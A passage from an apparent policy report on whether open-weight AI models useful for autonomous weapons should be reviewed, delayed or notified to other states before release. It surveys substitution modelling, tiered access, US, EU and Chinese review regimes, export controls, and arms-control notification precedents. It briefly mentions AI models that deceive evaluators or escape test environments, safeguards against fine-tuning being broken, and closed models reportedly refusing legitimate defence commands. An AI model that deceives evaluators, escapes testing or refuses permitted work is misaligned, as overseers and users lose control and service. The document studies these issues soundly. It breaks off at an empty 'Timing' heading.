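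Drone defence needs similar skills, because an interceptor has to recognise and follow a small aircraft. Its builders may prefer an open model if they don't want to send their footage to a foreign company. But openness does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Amodei rejects that general claim and expects the opposite in biology, where a virus might spread long before a vaccine is ready. Evidence from Ukraine suggests that drones also favour attackers, since cheap attack drones have forced defenders into expensive countermeasures.

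Open release allows outside scrutiny, which is especially valuable for weapons. If a widely used detector tends to mistake ambulances for military trucks, independent researchers can find the fault in a published model but not in one inside a sealed military system. This benefit shrinks once an army has fine-tuned the detector, because the researchers have only the original.

Openness also makes states less dependent on foreign suppliers. Özcan and colleagues note that the French company Mistral presents its open models as part of France's effort to gain sovereignty in AI. A defence ministry that holds the weights can keep using a model after a quarrel with the supplier's government. Economists have not measured most of these benefits. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models and had to infer their value from related work, such as an estimate that open-source software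 contributes about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. The benefits lost to a delay are therefore about as uncertain as the harm it might prevent.

### Commey's model of who is delayed

Withholding a model delays only people who can't get the same ability another way. Commey models this mathematically with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries can steal a model, copy its skills or use a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers mostly act only when access is easy. Defenders are numerous and often short of money. The developer chooses among four policies: controlled access through its own service, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions.

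The main assumption is that, while a model is withheld, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant chance of success from one month to the next. The rate λ is the average number of successes per year, so λ = 0.5 means an average wait of two years. If a group would gain an ability of size q from the model, the amount that immediate release adds by time t is

added ability = q × e^(−λt)

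The last factor is the probability that the group would still have no substitute. If adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders, and both would gain equally from the model, release adds more to defenders' ability. Society's total gain or loss also depends on opportunistic misuse, the other benefits of access, how well each side turns ability into attack or protection, and a one-time loss because nobody can recall the weights.

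With illustrative starting values, the best policy was to give selected defenders a head start of 1.72 years. Publishing at once with safeguards was a close second. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Open weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges tested and are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. It was best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest.

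Under the formula, the answer could differ greatly between military actors. Suppose, for illustration, that a major military needs three months on average to find a substitute for a new robot-control model, a smaller state one year, and an armed group five years. After a year of withholding, the chance of still having no substitute is about 2% for the major military, 37% for the smaller state and 82% for the armed group. On these figures, withholding mainly delays armed groups. But if the armed group can gain only a fifth as much military ability from the model as the smaller state can, because it lacks aircraft and engineers, its expected loss from withholding is only 16% of the smaller state's possible gain, compared with 37% for the smaller state itself. Withholding then affects the smaller state most.

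A second formula gives the chance that selected defenders have protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute and before the weights become public:

chance = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the defenders' rate of deployment and τ is the head start in years. A software company may be able to install a patch within weeks, but defending against drones mostly requires buying and delivering jammers, nets, guns and interceptors. If that takes two years on average and the adversary needs one, a sixty-day head start succeeds about 7% of the time, and even an unlimited one succeeds only a third of the time. Short notice of a release would therefore rarely give defenders time to prepare, although it might give a government time to object.

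Commey lists six inputs that nobody has measured, even for cyberattacks, where the evidence is best. For autonomous weapons the position is worse:

- **Adversaries' time to find a substitute.** This is effectively zero for ordinary detectors and unknown for robot-control models.
- **Defenders' time and cost to find one.** Unknown, and defenders include armies, police forces and airports with very different budgets.
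- **Time from having a model to having working protection.** Procurement records might give a rough figure, but nobody has assembled one for this purpose.
- **Attackers whom only an easy public release would enable.** Unknown, and probably the most important input for terrorism.
- **Cost of attack compared with defence.** Experience in Ukraine offers some evidence about drones, but not about the contribution of a particular AI model.
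- **How often closed models refuse legitimate defence work.** Unknown, because nobody has independently confirmed the 98% figure for military commands.

The model also fits weapons imperfectly. It separates adversaries from defenders, but an army can use the same drone for attack and defence. It assumes that each group finds substitutes independently, so it leaves out the case where one foreign release gives everyone a substitute on the same day. It is useful here as a list of questions for a reviewer. Anyone who claims that withholding an AI model gains time should be able to say who gains it and how much they gain.

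### Release by tiers

Few participants in this debate want to ban all open-weight models or exempt them all. Amodei calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says that Anthropic has never sought a ban. His proposal would require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release, and would tighten controls on advanced chips and large-scale distillation. According to The Free Press Journal, he says testing would need support from other countries, including China. MacCarthy also wants the same tests for open and closed models, and thinks the United States could win China's cooperation by requiring the tests for any model sold in the American market. The tests Amodei describes cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment flaws, so tests for autonomous weapons would have to be added.

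Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research institute, propose the most detailed middle course. How openly a model is released would depend on the risk found in testing. Most models would remain free to download. If a model's risk exceeded a set threshold, only approved researchers could download its weights, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank admit vetted users. Others could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

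Tiered access addresses a weakness in the case for review, which is that a reviewer who can only approve or forbid a release will be reluctant to forbid it. It suits weapons less well than medicine. Restricted downloads can leak, as Meta's first LLaMA model did. A sandbox prevents that, but an engineer testing a robot-control model needs to run it on a moving machine, possibly out of radio range. The authorities would also have to decide whether a foreign defence company counts as an approved user, a question that seldom arises with medical databases.

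### Measures short of withholding

Developers can stage a release. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it in 2019. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service for eleven days before publishing the weights. During a hosted period, the developer can watch for people trying to use the model to direct armed drones, then fix the model or reconsider releasing its weights. Eleven days is probably too short for that, and a small detection model may never have a hosted period.

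Developers could also filter the training data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons before training language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models stayed poor at the subject even after the researchers fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of such text, although the models could still use information supplied in a prompt. The method suits knowledge that takes a lot of text to relearn. It would do little about a detector, which can learn to recognise tanks from a few thousand pictures. Removing everything about following vehicles from a robot-control model's training data would also make the model useless for deliveries.

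Researchers have also tried to make finished models resist fine-tuning. One method, TAR, trains a model against simulated attempts to remove its safeguards. Another, "unlearning", tries to erase selected knowledge. Özcan and colleagues consider both promising but immature. In 2024, Qi and colleagues broke TAR's protection with small changes to the fine-tuning procedure. Even perfect resistance to fine-tuning would be self-defeating for object detectors, because most people download them to train them to recognize new objects.

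Licence terms are the least burdensome option for the developer, but Özcan and colleagues cite the Chinese military use of Llama, despite Meta's ban, as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce. In November 2024, days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT, Meta made an exception for American defence and national-security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Anduril. It soon extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 to several other allies and to NATO and EU institutions. The ban remained for everyone else, so whether the licence allowed military use came to depend on whose military it was.

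Meta's later models may come with different terms. Its Muse Spark 1.1 is closed, but in August 2026 the company was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2, according to MacCarthy. Other developers impose fewer restrictions. DeepSeek, for example, published its R1 model under the MIT licence, which does not restrict use, so an arms manufacturer can lawfully build on it. If a licence does forbid weapons work, a hosting site has grounds to remove a military derivative whose makers have stated its purpose.

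## Review by national authorities before release

Amodei and MacCarthy want governments to test both open and closed models before release, but no major government requires such testing for open-weight models. The American review is voluntary and reportedly excludes open-weight models. The European Union requires notice of the largest models, including open ones, while China assesses public AI services rather than published weights. None of these procedures appears to include a test for autonomous weapons.

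### The American voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials sixty days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary procedure for examining models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before offering it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing for developing or publishing models. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft from May had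 allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry pushed for 14.

The 30-day period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, not when it goes to the public. This suits a closed model, which a developer can offer to a few customers first and everyone else later. An open-weight release has no such stage unless the developer creates one, as Moonshot did by hosting Kimi K3 for eleven days before releasing the weights.

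The White House told leading AI companies on 4 August that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) separately reported the exemption. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, so officials could reverse the exemption without a new order.

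Even for closed models, the coverage of reviews is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. Political pressure may fill some of these gaps. When OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, the White House asked it to start with a small group of partners, and officials approved access one customer at a time, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026). Officials could not control access this way for a model that anyone can download.

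Including open models in the review would still not make it a weapons review, because the order's threshold concerns only cyber abilities. A model could be excellent at directing drones and still fall below the threshold. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national-security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

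### What has changed since August

The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework. It was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the range of models it covers among the things outsiders could not establish. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the exemption applies to every open-weight model or only to some.

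On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to apply to the wider industry. It might still affect some open releases, because OpenAI and Meta signed it. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These auditors would work for the companies, whereas a national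 review gives a public authority access to the model.

A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

### The export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after signing an order that ruled out compulsory licences under the new review, the administration used export controls to impose one. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even inside the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government let a limited set of vetted users back on to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

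The directive was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis uncertain. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted all foreign nationals and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter also did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop or produce. The stated concern was cybersecurity, so the directive is not a precedent for a finding about autonomous weapons.

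Lawyers also dispute whether giving someone access to a closed model is an export. Fable's users send requests and receive answers, but never receive the model. Commerce had long treated remote use of software as a service outside export law if the user received no technology or source code. The department could argue that a rival might copy the model's capabilities by asking it enough questions. That argument is probably not enough, according to Harvard Law Review, because the rules do not treat a theoretical chance of extracting technology as a release.

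This defence would not help a developer who sends weights abroad. Whoever receives the files has the working model, and according to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology. The Commerce Department would therefore have a better legal case for controlling transfers of weights than chat access, while the weights were still private.

### Published software and the remaining chokepoints

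American export rules generally exclude software published without limits on redistribution, so a developer might need a licence to send weights privately to one foreign company but not to post them publicly. The diffusion rule, which created the only export category designed for model weights, kept this exception, according to the text quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. The Commerce Department formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

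The exception protects free access to information and is sensible for material that people can already get, but it is less useful for deciding whether material should be published for the first time. It is unclear whether an "is informed" letter could prevent first publication, since publishing the weights removes them from the rules.

The Commerce Department has narrowed this exception for other software. People who publish source code for non-standard encryption still have to email the department and the NSA a copy or a link. A 2020 rule keeps control over files that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun, even if somebody posts them online. A comparable rule for AI could cover models fine-tuned to recognise military vehicles. It would apply to the military derivative but not the traffic detector, although the department would have to learn that the derivative existed.

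In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only "at the right chokepoints". Computing power is an obvious one. In mid-November the US Commerce Department issued a rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres in other countries, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as closing a loophole. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in a restricted country.

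That limit is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each rated at roughly 15,800 units. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, they could together train the robot-control model in about four days:

10^23 ÷ (760 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 330,000 seconds

The general model, at 9 × 10^24 operations, would take nearly a year to train, while the small detector needs only one graphics card. Chip controls could therefore slow a foreign developer of large models but would hardly affect the models most likely to run on a drone.

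Foreign developers also limit what a national control can achieve. The day after the Fable directive, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any business download and run it, according to Lawfare, a law and national security website. The United States could put such developers on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. It had not done so by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

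### Whether publishing weights is free speech

Requiring permission before publishing weights would face another obstacle in the United States, where courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraint (rules that stop people from speaking until an official approves). *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way.

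The closest precedent comes from encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, needed a government licence to share an encryption algorithm and the paper describing it. He sued, and according to Lawfare, a district court held that both the paper and the source code were speech. An appeal panel agreed with him in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Regulators loosened the rules before the rehearing, and SAN reports that the case ended without a final appellate ruling.

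Source code is written for people to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers that no one can read. One essay in Lawfare nonetheless argues that large language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. If they are pure speech, a restriction would have to survive strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a rule no broader than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* rejects the idea that a model's answers are ordinary communication between people, but accepts that weights may have some First Amendment protection.

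The "pure speech" argument is much weaker for the models closest to weapons. A detector produces boxes around vehicles and a robot-control model produces movements, so neither produces expression. A licensing rule limited to such models would probably be easier to defend than one that also covered general-purpose models.

The protections could draw on *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship. It requires a censor to decide quickly and to prove its case in court to block a film. Similarly, an authority reviewing AI models might have 30 days to examine a model, after which the developer could publish it unless a judge ordered otherwise. A classified threshold like the NSA's would work poorly in such a system because a developer cannot easily contest a standard it is not allowed to see.

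### NTIA's advice to monitor first

In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence about marginal risk to justify restricting weights at that time or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds chosen in advance, and intervene only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. Options for intervening included requiring licences before release and ordering hosting platforms to keep certain weights off their sites.

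For each risk, officials would keep a set of early indicators, a threshold for each and a list of possible responses. This method would suit autonomous weapons: an agency could record how often closed models succeed in flying an unfamiliar drone through a simulated search, and decide beforehand that a 50% success rate should trigger testing of the next open models. NTIA also advised asking whether a downstream control, such as restricting physical materials, would work better.

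NTIA called the lag between leading closed models and open ones the "policymaking runway". The UK estimated this lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks. The voluntary review could add a month, because American officials can examine a closed model up to 30 days before its developer's partners get it. Testing closed models is therefore useful even if open ones are exempt, but this benefit does not extend to weapons because the review measures only cyber skills.

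American policy in 2026 follows part of this advice by testing closed models and leaving open ones alone. But the administration has not published a threshold at which it would reconsider, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is monitoring open models or ignoring them.

### The European Union's notice to the Commission

The AI Act requires developers to give notice but not to get permission. A developer whose general-purpose model passes the threshold of 10^25 training operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it, or of learning that it will. Developers plan such large training runs well ahead, so the notice should usually arrive before release. The Act's preamble describes early notice as especially important for planned open-source releases, because compliance is harder to secure after release. This requirement is the nearest existing equivalent to a compulsory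 notice before an open-weight release, although it depends on computing power rather than ability with weapons.

After notifying the Commission, the developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk apply whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice also send the Commission a report on the model's risks, normally by the time of release, but they do not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

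Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) explains that developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from certain duties to document the model and inform companies that build on it, but still need a policy for respecting EU copyright law. They must also publish a summary of the training data. This summary could reveal that a developer had used military footage, although the Act requires it mainly to help copyright holders.

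The small detector is not a general-purpose model, so its developers do not have to give notice. The robot-control model probably isn't one either. Its training took around 10^23 operations, the Commission's rough minimum, but the Commission's guidelines also describe general-purpose models as generating language, images or video, and this one generates movements.

The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A "system" is a finished application, and the exclusion depends on how people use it. Suppose a French company publishes a general model for business customers and an army builds a swarm controller on it. The company had to assess its model for the risks the Act covers, but not for use in a weapon. The Act does not apply to the army's controller, so it does not require anyone to assess what the model adds to the weapon. National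 defence law might require that assessment, but only after the army has chosen the model.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw or recall a model. Recalling published weights could remove little beyond the official copies, so notifying the Commission is useful mainly if it acts before release.

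### China's filing and assessment rules

China's binding rules apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public on the mainland. Before launch, some services must undergo a security assessment and file details with regulators, who may also inspect the training data and algorithms. After launch, the company must control content, protect users and label AI-generated material. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that releasing weights alone may not clearly count as providing a service.

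Regulators probably see many of the leading open models anyway. A company such as DeepSeek or Moonshot usually offers its own chatbot, and filing that service gives officials a chance to examine the model behind it. A university that only posts a detector online has no service to file, and neither does a company that supplies a model privately to the army.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers more kinds of danger, but a national standards committee published it as non-binding guidance. These dangers include models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The framework recommends that developers check safety during training but gives no outside evaluator an enforceable right to examine a model. A 2025 edition also warned that AI could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, which is a different concern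 from a model's ability to find a vehicle or steer a drone. Nothing in Zhao's account suggests that either the rules or the framework includes a test for autonomous weapons.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including China and Russia. The United States has not, but the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy.

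Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a particular military target. For a drone with a recognition model, the last answer depends on the model's mistakes, the terrain and the orders for using the drone, so lawyers need engineers' help and test results. States conduct these reviews themselves and do not have to publish them. Few states are known to have a regular procedure.

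The duty to review a weapon falls on the state that intends to have it. A university that publishes a detector has no such duty, because it is not a state and has not acquired a weapon. Its government does not acquire one just because the files are on a server in its territory. If an army downloads the detector and connects it to an armed drone, that army's government has to review the drone with the detector inside. A second army that uses the same files needs its own review, because its drone and orders may differ.

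Open models are also harder to review because reviewers may not know what data the developer used or where the model fails. Developers could help by publishing that information with the weights. If soldiers retrain a detector every week on new footage, a review of the first version may be of little use for judging the tenth.

### Comparing four options

A government that wants to do more at release can choose voluntary testing, mandatory notice, licensing, or a ban on models that fail a test. The table assumes a capability threshold for autonomous weapons, similar to the thresholds on the illustrative ladder.

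| Option | Coverage | Delay | Enforceability | Cost to small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Developers who choose to take part, mostly large companies | Up to 30 days in the American scheme | Political pressure only | None if they stay out |
| Mandatory notice | All developers above the threshold whom the state can reach | None, or a fixed waiting period | Fines, but not for anonymous publishers | A short self-test and a form |
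| Licence | The same developers | Until the authority decides | Fines or prosecution; likely court challenge in the United States | Testing, legal advice and an uncertain wait |
| Ban after a failed test | Only models that the authority has tested | The time needed for the test | Fairly good for models that need cloud servers, poor for small files | Low for most, severe for a developer whose model fails |

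Incentives could bring more models into voluntary testing. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting leading companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation. This might work for OpenAI but not for a university, which has no use for antitrust protection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator in which AI companies would have a significant say over safety reviews. It would need seats for open-source developers, or the large companies could write rules that only they can afford to follow.

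Licensing is the most burdensome option for open release. Just Security warns that export controls would force developers of open models to check who their customers are, which would destroy the core of open access. It recommends deciding model by model, which an authority could do by banning the release of a model that fails a test. *Responsibility follows control* would allow a government to block a release only if safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. The small detector would never meet that condition, but a military derivative trained on scarce footage might, because an armed group would ignore rules on use.

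Mandatory notice looks like the best starting point because it can cover many developers with few staff. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 developers a year pass a simple screening test. If each notice takes two days to read, five officials could handle them all. A full review by ten people lasting 20 working days would take 200 days of work, about a year's work for one person. Reviewing all 500 models would therefore need about 500 staff, while reviewing only the 20 most worrying would need about 20.

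The notice would have to come with a waiting period, perhaps the sixty days in the earlier example, because otherwise the authority might receive it on the day of publication. During that period, the authority could ask for a review of a model that seemed to reach level 3, and seek a court order if the developer refused to wait. In the United States, this approach would probably be easier to defend than a general licence, because most developers would only have to provide information.

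Anonymous publishers and foreign developers with no business in the country would still escape review. For them, the authority would have to rely on hosting sites, cloud companies and whatever information other governments were willing to share.

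## What an international notification would contain

Before governments could pass developers' notices to one another, they would have to agree on what triggers a notice, who sends and receives it, what it contains, when it arrives and what the recipient may do. States already exchange notices about missile launches, disease outbreaks, genetically modified organisms and biological laboratories, but compliance has been mixed.

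| Arrangement | Trigger | Recipient | Timing | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet missile launch agreement, 1988 | Any launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile | The other party | At least 24 hours before launch | Seek consultations |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Launch of a ballistic missile or space rocket | All subscribing states | Before launch | Raise questions |
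| International Health Regulations, 2005 | Yes to two of four questions, or a case of certain diseases | World Health Organization (WHO) | Within 24 hours of the national assessment | Demand verification, warn other states |
| Cartagena Protocol, 2000 | First shipment of a living modified organism for release into the environment | The importing state | Before shipment | Consent, refuse or set conditions |
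| Biological Weapons Convention declarations, since 1987 | The calendar | All parties | By 15 April each year | Raise questions |

### Proposals made for AI so far

In 2023 OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures, which states use to reduce mistrust by sharing information or making contact. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) lists what participants suggested for large AI models: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards, labels for AI-generated content, joint testing and crisis exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. A system card resembles a notification in content, since it describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results. But developers usually publish system cards with the model or afterwards, and the workshop did not propose warning other states before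 a release.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Puscas for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reports how delegates from a range of countries scored ten suggestions from 1 to 4 in May 2024. Sharing good practice in testing averaged 3.5 for political acceptability, while a new UN expert group on confidence-building averaged 2.5, the lowest score. Advance notice of a model's release was not among the ten. The scores come from one workshop, but they suggest that states would rather exchange information than build new institutions to do it.

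The most detailed notification proposal is domestic. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a government tell a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive cyber system that can act without human approval of each operation. The notice would confirm that the government had completed its internal reviews and describe the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects. Of the six oversight bodies the paper examines, at most one, the American congressional intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give such committees access to secrets often exclude particular current operations.

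None of these proposals covers both open release and weapons capability, and no government or treaty body appears to have proposed a notice that does.

### Trigger

The health regulations have the most useful trigger for a subject without a clear boundary. National officials must notify the WHO of an event that meets at least two of four criteria: its impact is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it poses a significant risk of international spread, and it poses a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notice. Officials who know too little to judge an event can consult the WHO without formally notifying it.

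This method would suit AI models because no single measurement picks out the ones that matter for weapons. Its weakness is that officials in two countries can judge the same event differently.

A missile launch is easier to recognise, but the superpowers needed several agreements to broaden their coverage of launches. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, a 1971 agreement covered only launches that would leave the launching country's territory in the direction of the other party. A 1972 agreement required warnings to ships and aircraft, without requiring them to identify the hazard as a missile. The 1988 agreement closed these gaps for long-range and submarine-launched missiles. India and Pakistan's 2005 agreement still leaves out cruise missiles.

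A party can also avoid having to notify by not assessing whether a trigger has been met. Malik and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their proposal, where the duty begins once the government has found that a system passed its internal review, so a government that never makes that finding never has to notify anyone. They propose attaching the duty to the authorisation itself. The equivalent for AI models is to make developers answer the trigger questions whenever they plan to publish a model of a listed kind, whether or not they have tested it for military uses.

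### Sender

Companies and universities know what they are about to publish, but a notice between states has to come from a government. The health regulations address a similar problem by requiring each state to have a national focal point, an office that the WHO can reach at any hour and that collects reports from across the country. The authority that receives developers' notices could be the focal point for AI.

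It may be unclear which government should send the notice, because a developer might have its headquarters in France, its researchers in Canada and its files on an American website. The simplest rule is that the state where the developer is legally based sends it. If the developer is unknown, the state where the files are hosted could at least report what has been released.

A government might also stay silent. The WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from public reports, including a statement on the city health commission's website. It asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January, although the regulations required a reply within 24 hours. The delay shows that this duty is weak when a government hesitates, but the WHO could at least act on unofficial information and demand an answer. A state that notices an impressive robot-control model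 in a research paper should have the same right to ask about it.

Technical staff may handle notifications better than diplomats. The American and Soviet navies negotiated the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, and the American and Russian navies still run it. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the agreement may have survived because of this distance from politics. National AI testing institutes could work with each other directly in a similar way.

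### Recipient

The 1988 agreement has two parties, and Alberque and colleagues report no disruptions since it began, although most information about compliance is confidential. Russia says it kept sending notices after it stopped implementing the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023. Russia also notified the United States before firing an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024.

The Hague Code has about 145 subscribers but a poorer record. Russia began sending notices under it in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States and others were not doing the same. In 2010 the United States promised to give notice of its commercial and NASA space launches and of most long-range missile launches, according to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*. China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran and Israel are among the states outside the Code. States can still give notice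 without joining, as China did when it told "relevant countries", including the United States, about its 2024 missile test over the Pacific.

Geography helps decide which states should be told about a missile launch. The United States and 40 other states have urged governments to give early notice to the states that a launch might affect, as Kurs' *USA and 40 other states urge advance warning of intercontinental missile launches* reports. Anyone with an internet connection can download a published model, so states would have to choose whom to notify on some other basis, such as willingness to send notices in return.

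The contents of a notice matter because it may advertise a useful model to foreign armed forces. A famous laboratory publicizes its models anyway, so a notice adds little. But a foreign army might first learn of an obscure university group's model from the notice, and thieves could learn from it whose computers to break into before the release. Sending two versions of the notice would reduce this risk, though even the shorter one would attract some attention. All participating states could receive the short version, which would give the kind of model and the release date. The test results would go only to states that have a testing body, protect confidential information and send notices of their own.

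### Content

A notice can be useful without containing much detail. Under the 1988 agreement, each side gives the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. For a missile fired from a submarine, the launch area can be as vague as a quarter of an ocean, so the recipient learns that a test is coming but not where the submarine is. The notifying side also decides how large to draw the impact area. Under the Hague Code, states give the general class of missile or rocket and the launch window, area and direction.

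More detailed exchanges have been harder to sustain. The 1991 START treaty gave each side access to the other's telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits in flight, but those provisions lapsed in December 2009. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data. Disputes over missile defence, funding, liability and tax prevented it from ever opening.

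A model notice could expose secrets. Exact scores might reveal a developer's progress to competitors, and a description of how testers adapted the model to a drone would give others instructions to follow. The notice could instead give scores in bands and leave out the method. Some loss of secrecy is unavoidable, because recipients would have no reason to read a notice that left out the model's capabilities entirely. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) distinguishes measures concerned with capabilities, such as data exchange, from those concerned with behaviour, such as hotlines. A release date reveals only behaviour, so states will probably share it more readily than test results.

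A notice could also be false. Weapons inspectors can take physical measurements, such as the neutron readings they used under a 1987 treaty to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI has no equivalent method for detecting potential harm in advance. Shoker and colleagues warn that outsiders can rarely verify a system card, and that rival states have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models do.

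Open-weight models are a partial exception, because anyone can repeat the tests once the weights are public. The notice could also include a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them, so that recipients could confirm that the published model is the one described. Both checks work only after release. A government caught understating a model's abilities would lose credibility for its next notice, but the model would already be available.

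Many false notices would be honest mistakes. Puscas points out that states send incorrect declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention because they lack time or their agencies fail to coordinate. Testers can likewise underestimate what a model can do because they did not try hard enough to adapt it.

### Timing

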